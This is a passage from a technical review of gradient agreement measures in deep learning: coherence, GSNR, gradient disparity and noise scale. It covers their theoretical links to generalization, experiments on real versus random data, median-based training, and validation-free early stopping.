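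Chatterjee and Zielinski note that the converse of the theorem does not hold. A network can generalize well without coherence if it has very many examples or trains only briefly. With no training at all, the expected generalization gap is zero whatever the gradients look like. They use the stability argument to make one testable prediction, that the gap should never shrink as training continues if the learning rate is small enough.

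### How much of one step carries over

Liu and colleagues consider a single step. Their one-step generalization ratio, R, is the expected fall in test loss divided by the expected fall in training loss. Let G be the average gradient over the whole population that the data come from. The average gradient over n training examples is then G + e, where e is the sampling error, and over n test examples it is G + e′. After a small step against the training gradient,

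fall in training loss ≈ η (G + e) · (G + e)

fall in test loss ≈ η (G + e) · (G + e′)

The two errors are independent and zero on average, so the cross terms vanish, and the average squared length of e is tr(Σ)/n. This gives

expected fall in training loss = η (|G|² + tr(Σ)/n)

expected fall in test loss = η |G|²

R = |G|² / (|G|² + tr(Σ)/n) = 1 / (1 + B/n)

where B is the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues' formula for the progress made by a batch has the same form, with the whole training set now in the role of the batch. If B is 5,000, about 91% of the improvement carries over to new data with 50,000 training examples, but only 50% with 5,000.

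Liu and colleagues write the ratio in terms of single parameters:

R = 1 − (1/n) × sum over parameters j of [Wⱼ / (rⱼ + 1/n)]

where rⱼ is the GSNR of parameter j and Wⱼ is its share of the fall in training loss. A parameter with low GSNR reduces R most if it also accounts for much of the training progress.

The difference between the two expected falls in loss is η tr(Σ)/n, which is the amount one step adds to the generalization gap. The spread of the gradients, tr(Σ), therefore determines how fast the gap grows per step, and the noise scale determines how fast it grows relative to training progress. A run with a high noise scale but tiny gradients may add almost nothing to the gap.

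All of this requires the training and test gradients to have the same distribution, which Liu and colleagues call the "non-overfitting limit approximation". It holds at the start of training, when the parameters are random and do not depend on the training data, but fails once the network has fitted that data. Suppose the model has reduced its error on every toy training example to 0.1. On the random dataset, each training gradient then has length 0.1, while the held-out gradient still has length 1. On the real dataset, the lengths are 0.14 and 0.40. The assumption fails on both datasets, but by much more on the random one, where the model is memorizing.

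Liu and colleagues tested the formula by training small networks on handwritten digits. They varied the network width, used between 1,000 and 15,000 training examples, and randomized up to half the labels. For each combination, they trained on ten separate training sets and compared the measured R with the value predicted from the gradients. The two agreed closely early in training. By epoch 2,500 the predictions were less accurate, but they still correlated strongly with the measured values across settings. On CIFAR-10 the match was imperfect even at the start, and they attribute this to batch normalization. In a small regression problem, the predicted ratio had dropped considerably by the time training converged. GSNR may therefore still help rank networks late in training, even though the formula no longer gives the right value.

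In *Accelerating Large Batch Training via Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio (GSNR)*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the result well outside the early phase of training. They add up the one-step gap over entire training runs to justify an optimizer that takes smaller steps on parameters with low GSNR. They also note that GSNR tends to zero as training converges, so we should expect a low value late in training in any network.

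Litman and Guo avoid the comparison with a separate test set by treating each example in a minibatch as a test case for the others. They derive a rule for each parameter: update it only if

(mean gradient in the batch)² > variance in the batch / (b − 1)

This holds exactly when the product of two different examples' gradients for that parameter is positive on average over all pairs in the batch. The derivation still assumes fresh minibatches, because examples the network has already trained on are no longer fair test cases for one another.

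### From the generalization penalty to gradient disparity

Forouzesh and Thiran derive disparity from what they call the generalization penalty, the extra loss on one minibatch when the network has taken its step on another. With g₁ and g₂ for the two minibatch gradients and a loss that is roughly linear over one step,

penalty on batch 1 ≈ η g₁ · (g₁ − g₂)

penalty on batch 2 ≈ η g₂ · (g₂ − g₁)

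sum of penalties ≈ η |g₁ − g₂|²

The penalties sum to the learning rate η times the squared gradient disparity. Each penalty is η tr(Σ)/b on average, which is Liu and colleagues' one-step gap with a minibatch in place of the training set.

To avoid relying on linearity, Forouzesh and Thiran base their main argument on PAC-Bayesian theory. This theory bounds the average error of networks whose parameters are drawn at random from a distribution around the trained values. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here the two distributions surround the parameters reached by a step on batch 1 and those reached by a step on batch 2.

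To calculate the divergence, Forouzesh and Thiran assume that both clouds are Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. It is then

KL = η² |g₁ − g₂|² / (2σ²)

and for two batches of size b, with probability at least 1 − δ,

sum of expected penalties ≤ 2 × √[(2 KL + 2 ln(2b/δ)) / (b − 2)]

If η and σ stay constant, gradient disparity is the only part of this bound that changes during training, which is the argument for tracking it.

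The bound is too weak to show that a penalty is small. The penalties are differences in error rate, so their sum can't exceed 2. With δ = 0.05 and batches of 128, the size Forouzesh and Thiran normally used, the bound is about 0.74 even if the two gradients are identical and the true penalties are zero. The bound also assumes that the network's parameters follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, but ordinary training produces a single set of parameters, and nobody measures σ. As σ shrinks towards zero, the divergence grows without limit for any nonzero disparity. The theorem therefore gives a reason to monitor disparity but doesn't provide a threshold for concern.

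It also assumes that each batch is independent of the network updated on the other one. From the second epoch on, the network has already trained on both. Treating the training set as the entire population and the batches as random draws from it could rescue the argument, but the result would then only describe how training batches affect one another. A network that had memorized every example perfectly would have no penalty and no disparity. Forouzesh and Thiran acknowledge that measures of this kind are uninformative when gradients are very small. In their experiments, overfitting began well before that point, so disparity might still work as a stopping rule, but that is an empirical matter.

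### Fitted examples lower coherence

As the toy data showed, coherence can fall without any memorization, because the network has fitted some of its examples. Coherence is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared gradient length. If a share p of the examples keep their gradients and the rest have none, the numerator is multiplied by p² and the denominator by p, so coherence is multiplied by p.

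The table shows what happens if coherence starts at 0.02 and the network fits 90% of its examples (p = 0.1). Gradient lengths are scaled so that the initial average squared length is 1.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared gradient length | 1 | 0.1 |
| Squared length of the average gradient | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Total variance, tr(Σ) | 0.98 | 0.0998 |
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.002 |
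| Noise scale | 49 | 499 |
| m-coherence of 50,000 examples | 1,000 | 100 |
| Typical distance between two gradients | 1.40 | 0.45 |

The noise scale has risen tenfold, although the gradients of the remaining examples agree with one another exactly as much as before. The calculation is the same whether the network fitted the other 90% by learning a general rule or by memorizing each example.

In practice, fitted examples keep small gradients. Chatterjee and Zielinski show that if these are orthogonal to one another and to the gradients of the other examples, the upper bound on coherence for a sample of m examples approaches 1/m (an m-coherence of 1) as the network fits the last of them. They found that coherence rises and then falls in this way on both real and random data, and they attribute the pattern to optimization rather than generalization.

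Chatterjee and Zielinski don't regard the fall as harmless, though. Once a few unfitted examples dominate the average gradient, each has more influence on the direction of the next step, and Chatterjee and Zielinski see this as a reason to stop early. Their argument is reasonable for the direction of the step, but their proof implies that the effect of swapping one example on the parameters depends on the spread of the gradients, which has shrunk in the table. Whether late training does much damage depends on how many of these small steps follow.

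Dividing coherence by p would undo the effect if every gradient were either zero or unchanged. But real gradients shrink gradually, and the examples that still have large gradients are usually the hard ones, which may have had less in common from the start. Comparing two runs at the same training loss is safer than comparing early and late values from one run.

### What the theorems allow us to infer

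The theorems support the prediction that if the noise scale is large compared with the number of training examples, the next step on fresh data will probably lower the training loss much more than the test loss. This applies to the first pass through a dataset, and to language models that see most of their text only once. The stability argument gives a qualitative reason to expect a small generalization gap when gradients have agreed strongly from the beginning of training. Neither result lets us infer memorization from low coherence or a high noise scale, since a network that has fitted most of its data by a general rule can show both.

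A small expected gap doesn't rule out memorization of particular examples either. If a network classified all 50,000 of its training examples correctly, but 500 of them only because it had trained on them, the expected gap in accuracy would be one percentage point.

All three theorems assume that test data come from the same source as the training data, so learning a shortcut that holds throughout that source counts as generalization. Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, extend Liu and colleagues' formula to optimizers that rescale each parameter's step, and they warn that the dominant gradient direction often reflects a spurious correlation. They also describe how Michalkiewicz and colleagues (2023) used GSNR to suppress overly predictive parameters so that a model would cope better with data from new sources. Jiang and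 colleagues instead favor parameters with high GSNR, because they want a small generalization gap on data from the same source.

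## Experiments on real and random data

The theorems assume fresh examples, so we need experiments to learn what gradient agreement reveals about a network that has trained on the same examples many times. The simplest experiment is to train one network on real data and an identical network on the same amount of random data. Random data contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so the network has to memorize them. A reliable sign of memorization should therefore differ between the two runs.

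### ResNet-50 on photographs and on noise

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained two copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. One learned from ImageNet photographs, and the other from a version of ImageNet with every photograph replaced by random pixels, so that nothing in an image predicted its label. They trained both with plain stochastic gradient descent, using batches of 4,096, a constant learning rate of 0.5 and no dropout or other technique against overfitting. Both copies reached zero training loss and almost perfect training accuracy, but only the one trained on photographs could classify new images.

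Chatterjee and Zielinski measured the network's m-coherence on 50,000 examples each time the training loss fell by another 1%. On photographs, m-coherence began at around 1, rose to about 40 within the first few epochs and returned to around 1 at the end. It stayed near 20 for most of the drop in loss. On random pixels it rose and fell in the same way but usually stayed below 5. A step on one photograph therefore helped tens of others in the sample, whereas a step on one noise image helped only one or two. The peak on photographs corresponds to a noise scale of about 1,250 examples, and an m-coherence of 5 to about 10,000.

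The network takes more epochs to fit noise than to fit photographs, so comparing them by epoch is misleading. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore also plotted m-coherence against training loss, and the difference in coherence remained. In a variant with random labels instead of random pixels, they rescaled every minibatch gradient to the same length. Coherence was still much higher on the real data, so a few batches with unusually large gradients can't account for the result.

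Chatterjee had earlier seen signs of the same effect on the MNIST digits with shuffled labels. The more labels were wrong, the more slowly the loss fell at the start. A small gradient step lowers the average loss at a rate of |G|², where G is the average gradient, so a slower fall indicates a shorter average gradient. If the individual gradients are about equally long at the start of every run, a shorter average means that they agree less.

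### High coherence on random data

AlexNet, an older image network with fewer layers, gave a very different result. On random pixels, its m-coherence reached about 40, again in a sample of 50,000, and stayed high for a long stretch of training. This was the same value ResNet-50 had reached on real photographs. AlexNet was memorizing every example, but someone who saw only this run would have concluded that each example was helping dozens of others.

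Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that AlexNet's peak on photographs was more than twice as high as its peak on noise, which came much later in training. Both points are fair, but they depend on comparing matching runs on real data and noise, and an engineer who wants to know whether one network is memorizing one dataset doesn't have such a pair.

Chatterjee and Zielinski's *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All* (2020) reports m-coherence for ResNet and Inception networks trained on ImageNet with various amounts of label noise. Even with completely random labels, m-coherence reached the hundreds, whereas it would have been close to 1 if the networks had fitted each photograph separately.

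That figure is probably too high, because Chatterjee and Zielinski measured it with their first workaround for batch normalization, which inflated coherence. In their later measurements on ResNet-50, coherence was much higher with real labels than with random ones. m-coherence also grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so a figure in the hundreds can be compared with the 40 above only if the samples are of similar size. None of this explains the AlexNet result, because AlexNet had no batch normalization.

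We should also expect some agreement between gradients when the labels are random but the photographs are real, because photographs share edges, textures and shapes whatever their labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on fresh images. The initial training helped in some settings and hurt in others. Where it helped, the network must have learned something about images in general while memorizing labels. This shared structure can make gradients agree even though it doesn't help predict the labels of new images.

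Random pixels and random labels are different tests, so a measure that passes one may fail the other. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that their networks began to fit random pixels sooner than random labels.

### Does looking at single layers help?

Chatterjee and Zielinski explain the AlexNet result by measuring each layer separately. The whole-network figure is a weighted average, so a low value in one layer may not show if other layers have high values. On noise images, the m-coherence of AlexNet's first layer was about 1, so each image pushed that layer in its own direction. On photographs, it was well above 1. In the layers nearest the output, noise and photographs gave comparable values. The difference in the first layer also appeared when they used all 1,281,167 training images instead of a sample.

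A toy network shows why the examples' gradients agree in later layers. The network has a hidden layer between the features and the output, and is trained on the "random" toy dataset, in which each of the four examples has only a private feature. In the first layer, each example changes only the weight of its own feature, so m-coherence is 1. But once the first layer has memorized the examples, the hidden neuron gives a suitable signal for all four, and their gradients change the weight from that neuron to the output in the same way. The m-coherence of the second layer is therefore 4, the highest possible value for four examples. The m-coherence of the whole network is between 1 and 4, even though the network has only memorized.

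The toy model also shows a limit of the layer-by-layer method. Suppose one hidden neuron receives the feature all the examples share and another receives only private features. After training, the first neuron's signal is useful on new examples and the other's is not. Yet the output weights of both neurons have a coherence of 1 on the training set. High coherence in a layer therefore can't show that the layer below has found anything that generalizes. Chatterjee and Zielinski acknowledge this and add that stiffness and plain inner products are equally affected.

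The account is convincing as an explanation of AlexNet, because it follows from the weighted-average theorem and the toy network reproduces it. It is much weaker as a diagnostic, because Chatterjee and Zielinski looked at the separate layers after the whole-network figure had come out wrong, and they had no prior rule for which layer to trust.

Where memorization happens in a network depends on what the network has to memorize, so always checking the first layer would be a poor rule. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained several image networks with some of the labels shuffled and examined how well each layer's signals separated the classes. Early layers still grouped the mislabelled images by their true class, even after the network had learned the wrong labels. Only the last few layers regrouped them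 by the labels they had been given. Resetting late layers to their weights from an earlier epoch restored much of the network's ability to generalize.

Stephenson and colleagues analyzed signals rather than the coherence of each layer, so we can't infer m-coherence in those late layers from their result. But it suggests that a check designed for random pixels would measure the wrong layers for detecting wrong labels, which are a far more common problem in real datasets. Taking the lowest value over all layers would avoid having to choose one, but a low value would be hard to interpret because coherence also falls to about 1 at the end of training on real data. Chatterjee and Zielinski leave open the problem of finding a measure that accounts for the network's structure.

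It is also unclear why ResNet-50 gave the expected result without any of this. Batch normalization may be part of the reason, since ResNet-50 uses it and this AlexNet did not. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) derives the gradient for a network that has fitted every example in a batch except one outlier. Without batch normalization, the gradient is a multiple of the outlier's own input. With it, the outlier's error also passes through the batch's shared mean and variance, which adds a component along the other examples' inputs and turns the update away from the direction that is best for most examples. This would make memorization easier to see in networks with batch normalization. However, the derivation covers only a single outlier, and every image in a dataset of random pixels is an outlier.

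### Why coherence rises and then falls

In most of Chatterjee and Zielinski's experiments, m-coherence started low, rose to a peak and returned to about 1, on real and random data alike. (A simple network on MNIST was an exception. Its coherence started high, probably because digits are so easy to tell apart.)

The fall comes from fitted examples, whose gradients have become small. Chatterjee tracked this change on MNIST by splitting the decrease in loss at each step into the parts due to correctly labelled and mislabelled digits. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, the correctly labelled digits contributed more at first. After a few steps the mislabelled digits contributed more, because the network had already fitted the correctly labelled ones. These estimates used only 400 examples and 600 of the network's weights, but the crossover disappeared when Chatterjee assigned the "correct"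 and "mislabelled" tags at random, as expected if the effect is real.

*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) describes the same shift, in which a few difficult examples come to dominate the gradient once the network classifies the ordinary ones correctly. It also quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski's 2020 conclusion that the data support a connection between alignment and generalization but that "this connection is complicated".

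The rise in m-coherence can happen in two ways. In some networks, the weights that already have high coherence come to account for a larger part of the gradient. This happens in a two-layer toy model trained on the "real" dataset, in which all the examples share a useful feature. The model multiplies two weights for each feature, so the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other, and a pair grows faster as it gets larger. The shared feature's pair grows fastest at first because every example supports it, and it soon dominates the gradient. As a result, m-coherence rises from 2.5 to nearly 4, whereas in the one-layer model it stays at 2.5.

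Coherence can also rise within a single weight. Chatterjee and Zielinski fit a line through the origin to two points, (2, 3) and (1, 9), by adjusting its slope. With half the squared error as the loss and a starting slope of −5, the gradients develop as follows:

| Slope | Gradient from (2, 3) | Gradient from (1, 9) | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −26 | −14 | 0.92 |
| −1 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −8 | 0.74 |
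| 3 | 6 | −6 | 0 |

At first, the gradients from both points move the slope upward, but the gradient from (2, 3) is larger in magnitude. The two gradients become equal at a slope of −1, where coherence peaks. At a slope of 3 they cancel, and training stops. One weight can't store two examples separately, so coherence rises and falls here without any change from learning to memorizing.

AlexNet's m-coherence on noise images also spikes briefly into the thousands in the first few steps. With 1,000 classes, a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of about 6.9, and a badly initialized network starts above that. All the examples push it towards more even predictions, and the test loss falls along with the training loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski leave this spike out of their usual plots, and a monitor would have to ignore it too.

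Chatterjee and Zielinski report that Liu and colleagues, using GSNR, saw gradient agreement increase during training on real data but not on random labels. With a different measure, Chatterjee and Zielinski saw it increase on random data too, slightly in ResNet-50 and strongly in AlexNet. The direction in which agreement changes therefore doesn't prove whether a network is learning something general or has begun to memorize.

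### Memorization of real photographs

Random data differ from real data in many ways besides forcing a network to memorize. A stricter test uses the same photographs and labels throughout and changes only whether the network generalizes. Mehta and colleagues did this by changing the scale of the network's random initial weights.

Their simplest network had one hidden layer, whose neurons passed their input through a sine function. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), it always reached perfect training accuracy. But as they increased the starting weights of the hidden layer, test accuracy fell until the network had memorized the training set and did no better than chance on new images. They call this extreme memorization.

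The mathematics explains why the scale matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of the starting weights and d the distance between two images. Mehta and colleagues prove that, on average over the random starting weights,

overlap between the hidden signals of two images ≤ (number of hidden neurons) × exp(−σ²d²/2)

If σd is 1, the limit is 0.61 per neuron, and tripling σ lowers it to 0.01. With large starting weights, even two very similar cat photographs produce unrelated hidden signals. The gradients of the output weights are proportional to these signals, so they are also unrelated, and a step on one photograph doesn't improve the output for the other. Training doesn't change this, because the gradients are tiny compared with the weights and the hidden layer barely moves.

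Within-class alignment, the measure Mehta and colleagues designed for this problem, fell as the scale increased and correlated well with test accuracy on all three datasets. It also tracked differences in generalization between network designs. With the more common ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, increasing the scale reduced both test accuracy and alignment less. This is better evidence than the contrast between photographs and noise, because agreement tracked generalization even when the data stayed the same.

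Gradient diversity, however, did not correlate with generalization in the same experiments. Diversity is the reciprocal of m-coherence, which separated photographs from noise in ResNet-50. It is averaged over all the examples, and the measure that succeeded here was restricted to single classes. Diversity probably failed because gradients from different classes conflict. Chatterjee and Zielinski correctly object that measures based on classes don't extend naturally to models that predict numbers or generate text, so those models lack the version of the measure that worked best here.

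In their own experiment on real photographs, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 eight times, up to 50% training accuracy, and counted how often it still misclassified each ImageNet photograph. From these counts they built an "easy" and a "hard" dataset, each with 500,000 training images, and trained a new network on each. Coherence was significantly higher on the easy photographs, and the generalization gap was smaller. The network trained on hard photographs correctly classified only 17% of new easy ones, compared with 71% for the network trained on easy ones.

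Chatterjee and Zielinski tested whether easy photographs simply have larger gradients by training AlexNet on a single photograph at a time. It needed an average of 43.12 steps for a very easy photograph and 40.76 for a very hard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. A photograph is easy because of what it has in common with the rest of the dataset, as the coherent-gradients hypothesis predicts.

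All these experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used image networks that are small by current standards. Chatterjee and Zielinski list language, speech and transformers among the cases still to be tested. More recent papers tend to introduce new measures instead of repeating the comparison of real and random data. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) compares the gradient of each example with the model's weights. In its experiments, which include large training runs and noisy inputs and labels, coherence among gradient directions was associated with good generalization. This supports the general idea, but it doesn't show whether an m-coherence of 40 means the same thing in a newer network.

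*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) defines "coherence" differently, as the share of the expected fall in loss that the optimizer achieves. This takes far less computation because it uses the ordinary loss log and needs no per-example gradients. But it measures agreement between successive steps rather than between examples, and the two can differ whenever the loss surface curves, so its values can't confirm or refute the earlier results.

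### Training without the weak directions

The results so far show only that agreement and generalization tend to occur together. To test whether disagreement helps cause memorization, one can remove the parts of the gradient that few examples support and see whether the network still memorizes.

Suppose training on the toy datasets uses the median of the four per-example gradients for each weight instead of the average. Only one example in four has a nonzero gradient for a private feature, so the median is zero. All four have the same gradient for the shared feature, so the median equals the average. The model then learns only the shared feature on the real dataset and nothing on the random one, and the generalization gap is zero on both.

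Chatterjee tried a milder version, winsorized gradient descent, on MNIST. For each weight, it ranks the gradients of the 100 examples in a minibatch and clips the most extreme values to a cutoff before averaging, so that no single example can move the weight far. At level 2, it clips the two largest and the two smallest. The network had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and trained for 100 epochs.

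Ordinary training fitted the wrong labels. With winsorization at level 2 or above, training accuracy never exceeded the share of labels that were correct. That share is 77.5% when 25% of the labels are shuffled, because some shuffled labels are right by chance. Overfitting also grew more slowly at higher levels. With strong winsorization, however, training accuracy reached a maximum and then declined, partly because following the average of clipped gradients is not guaranteed to reduce the loss.

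Winsorization needs per-example gradients, which makes it impractical for ImageNet and impossible with batch normalization. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore split each batch into three micro-batches of 256 images, computed the gradient of each and took the median of the three for every weight. If only one micro-batch has a nonzero gradient for a weight, say 0.3, the average is 0.1 but the median is 0. If all three gradients are 0.1, both are 0.1. As a control, they ran the same program with the average in place of the median.

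The experiments used ResNet-50, trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet, on ImageNet with half the images replaced by noise, and on noise alone. On noise alone, the network memorized the training set when updated with the average of the gradients, but learned nothing when updated with the median. The other results are below, with test accuracy calculated as training accuracy minus the generalization gap.

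| Training images | Method | Training accuracy | Generalization gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real | Average | about 100% | 47.15 points | about 53% |
| All real | Median | almost 100% | 43.34 points | at most 57% |
| Half noise | Average | about 100% | 77.13 points | about 23% |
| Half noise | Median | below 50% | 25.90 points | at most 24% |

When half the images were replaced by noise, using the median reduced the gap by about 51 points. The network learned the real photographs well but did not learn the noise, whereas with ordinary averaging it learned both. Removing weakly supported directions stopped the network from memorizing noise, which is strong evidence that those directions cause memorization.

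Test accuracy rose by about one point at most. Almost all of the reduction in the gap came from lower training accuracy, because the network no longer fitted the noise images. Memorizing 50% noise evidently did little harm to what the network learned from the real photographs, compared with skipping the noise. On purely real data, the gap shrank by only 3.81 points, so test accuracy could have risen by no more than that.

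It isn't clear how much of the benefit is specific to the median. The ordinary run learned the noise images later than the real ones, so stopping it early would also have prevented it from learning many of them. The median was sensitive to its settings. Training on data that was half noise became unstable when Chatterjee and Zielinski lowered the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.1, and larger micro-batches weaken the median's effect because each one then contains a mix of all kinds of examples.

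A harder problem is that rare but useful photographs also have weakly supported gradients. If a dataset has only one picture of a bird species, the median will tend to discard what is particular to that picture, just as it discards noise. By Feldman's argument, this should reduce accuracy on later pictures of that species. On real data, the median slowed training slightly once the network had learned about half of the images, as one would expect if it suppresses gradients from rare examples. The overall gap and accuracy don't show which photographs the network learned less well.

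These interventions show that networks memorize noise through directions that few examples support. They do not change how useful coherence is as a warning sign, because taking a median does not require measuring coherence. Measured coherence can also be high during memorization, as it was in AlexNet.

### Training without minibatch noise

Full-batch training removes minibatch noise, because every step follows the exact average gradient, so it can test two opposing ideas about that noise. If disagreement between gradients goes with memorization, the noise may be the cause, and exact gradients may be better. Many researchers have believed instead that the noise makes networks generalize, for instance by moving them out of poor solutions.

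In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. The network reached 95.68% accuracy on held-out images, comparable to a strong minibatch baseline. Both methods used data augmentation, which randomly makes slight changes to the training images, such as shifting or mirroring them. When the team also removed the randomness from augmentation, the network still scored over 95%. Chatterjee had found that full-batch and minibatch training generalize similarly on MNIST, a far easier task.

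With default settings, full-batch training neither fitted the training data well nor generalized. To get the result, Geiping and colleagues had to train for more steps, limit the length of the gradient aggressively and add explicit regularization, a penalty in the loss that favors some solutions over others. They describe full-batch training as far less efficient than the usual method and don't recommend it for practical use.

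This experiment separates minibatch noise from disagreement among per-example gradients, which are often both called "gradient noise". Minibatch noise is the error in the steps taken during training, and it is zero in a full-batch run. Disagreement among per-example gradients is a property of the network and its data, so it exists in a full-batch run too. An engineer could measure it there by drawing minibatches from the training set without using them to update the network. The coherent-gradients hypothesis depends only on the per-example gradients, because shared directions add up in the average whatever the batch size. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore predict that full-batch training should also generalize on ImageNet. Disagreement can thus be a sign of memorization even if minibatch noise neither causes memorization nor prevents it.

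The regularization complicates this a little. Geiping and colleagues build on a finding of Barrett and Dherin from 2020, that training with a learning rate η behaves approximately as if it were minimizing a modified loss:

modified loss = loss + (η/4) × average squared length of the minibatch gradients

For batches of size b, that average is |G|² + tr(Σ)/b, where tr(Σ) is again the spread of the per-example gradients. Minibatch training therefore mildly penalizes disagreement. The tr(Σ) term disappears in full-batch training, but an explicit penalty can restore it. So the experiment shows that networks can generalize without random steps, but not that they would generalize equally well without any pressure to keep per-example gradients small or similar.

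*Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (2022) gives reason to think this pressure matters. In its experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), large-batch training with a penalty on the gradients of small micro-batches recovered the test accuracy of small-batch training. The benefit broke down when the micro-batches grew to as many as 2,560 images. This may be because, in the formula, disagreement counts only a twentieth as much in a micro-batch of 2,560 as in one of 128.

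## Batch disagreement as a signal to stop training

An engineer can track a measure of disagreement across epochs and stop training when it worsens, even without a matching run on random data. Several groups have tested gradient measures as stopping signals, usually against the standard method, which needs held-out data.

### Why avoid held-out data

Training loss tends to keep falling as training continues. Loss on new data falls at first, but then levels off and often rises. Engineers therefore set aside part of the data as a validation set, measure the loss on it after each epoch, and stop training when it rises. Since the validation loss fluctuates, they usually wait for several rises before stopping, a number called the patience.

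A small validation set gives a noisy estimate, and a large one leaves fewer examples for training, which hurts most when data are scarce. In k-fold cross-validation, the engineer splits the data into k parts and trains k networks, each with a different part held out. Every example is then used for both training and validation, but each network still trains on only part of the data, and five-fold cross-validation takes about four times as much computation as one run on all the data.

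Wrong labels in the validation set also make its loss a poor guide to performance on correctly labelled data. A signal based on training gradients can be used without holding out data, but it is less obvious why it should cope better with wrong labels, since the training labels are just as bad.

### When the average gradient looks like sampling noise

An early proposal came from Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*. Their starting point is that the full-batch gradient is itself only an estimate, because the training set is a sample from a larger population. Suppose a parameter's gradient is zero on average over that population. Its average over n training examples will still miss zero, and the square of the error will be about the variance divided by n. A squared average of that size is no evidence that the parameter should move. Their evidence-based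 criterion is to stop when

average over parameters of [n × (mean gradient)² / variance] < 1

Training stops when the average GSNR falls below 1/n. Litman and Guo's rule for updating single parameters applies a very similar test within one batch.

With minibatches of size b, b replaces n and the minibatch gradient replaces the mean gradient. If the variances are known exactly, the expected value of the left side is 1 − b/n + b × (average GSNR), so it crosses 1 at the same point as before. But this expected value can't be more than b/n below 1, which is 0.003 for batches of 128 from 50,000 examples. Because this gap is so small, the criterion needs smoothing, and Mahsereci and colleagues use a running average.

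In one test they trained a simple classifier on 200 breast-cancer cases. When 60 of the cases were held out for validation, the validation loss fell throughout training, so it never indicated when to stop. In a run on all 200 cases, the criterion stopped training somewhat early, but the test loss was already lower than the run with held-out cases ever reached. On MNIST, the criterion did at least as well as a 10,000-image validation set in three minibatch runs. In a full-batch run it stopped too early, at a test loss of about 0.12 compared with 0.09.

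The criterion stops training early on the assumption that training passes a better solution on its way to the minimum of the training loss. Mahsereci and colleagues built artificial problems where this assumption fails, by choosing starting weights from which the model could not overfit, and the criterion still stopped training. On real data, when they classified company web pages by industry, the test loss flattened without rising, and the criterion stopped training as the flattening began. This still worked better than stopping with a validation set, which left the network a fifth less data to learn from. The average gradient can become small relative to its noise whether or not a network is overfitting, so the criterion is a poor sign of memorization even where it is a useful stopping rule.

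### Gradient disparity as a stopping rule

Forouzesh and Thiran turned gradient disparity, which they had derived from the penalty for stepping on one batch instead of another, into the following procedure:

1. Draw five minibatches from the training set, normally of 128 examples each.
2. Divide each example's loss by the standard deviation of the losses in its batch, and compute the gradient of each batch's average rescaled loss.
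3. Average the distances between the ten pairs of gradients.
4. Stop at the fifth epoch in which this average has risen.

The five rises need not be consecutive. A stricter version of the rule requires five in a row.

Forouzesh and Thiran rescaled the losses rather than the gradients, since rescaling the gradients would hide cases in which one batch's gradient shrinks and another's doesn't, a possible sign of overfitting. In a test on 12,800 CIFAR-10 images, disparity had a correlation of 0.91 with the test loss when they rescaled the losses, and 0.79 when they rescaled the gradients.

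The rescaling may also explain part of the rise that triggers the rule. Suppose the network has fitted half of its examples, and the other half have wrong labels to which it gives a probability of 0.01. If it memorizes those labels enough to raise the probability to 0.5, their loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7, a factor of almost seven, but their gradients at the output only halve. The distance between batch gradients divided by the spread of the losses therefore more than triples. The same would happen if the second half were difficult photographs with correct labels and the network were learning them by a general rule.

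### Tests against cross-validation

The most practical test used MRNet, a set of 1,370 knee MRI exams. Forouzesh and Thiran trained networks on 1,130 of the exams to detect three conditions, and tested them on 120 others. The scores below are AUC percentages. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen exam with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing scores 50.

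| Condition | Cross-validation, five rises | Disparity, five rises | Cross-validation, five in a row | Disparity, five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 71.0 | 72.7 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Ligament (ACL) tear | 79.8 | 81.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Meniscal tear | 73.5 | 74.1 | 72.1 | 73.8 |

Disparity did better in all six comparisons, by about 1.5 points on average, though some of the gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. For abnormalities, whether training stopped after five rises in total or five in a row mattered about ten times as much as which signal was used.

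Better timing also doesn't explain the whole gain. The networks in five-fold cross-validation trained on 80% of the data, while the network that used disparity trained on all of it. Forouzesh and Thiran conclude that when labels are clean, both methods find the right moment to stop, and the extra data explain disparity's higher accuracy. With only 256 MNIST digits, disparity gave 79.1% accuracy and cross-validation 62.6%. With the best patience for each method, the scores were 87.3% and 84.8%, so most of that gap came from the patience setting.

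For noisy labels they ran a fairer control, which used ten-fold cross-validation to choose the stopping epoch, then retrained on the whole dataset and stopped at that epoch. With half of the labels random, disparity gave 37.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 35.4% for the control. With 1,280 images from CIFAR-100 the figures were 3.7% and 1.7%, where guessing gives 1%. On the full MNIST training set they were 97.32% and 97.31%. In three of the four settings disparity gave a higher test loss than the control, so its advantage with noisy labels is real but small, and it depends on whether one measures accuracy or loss.

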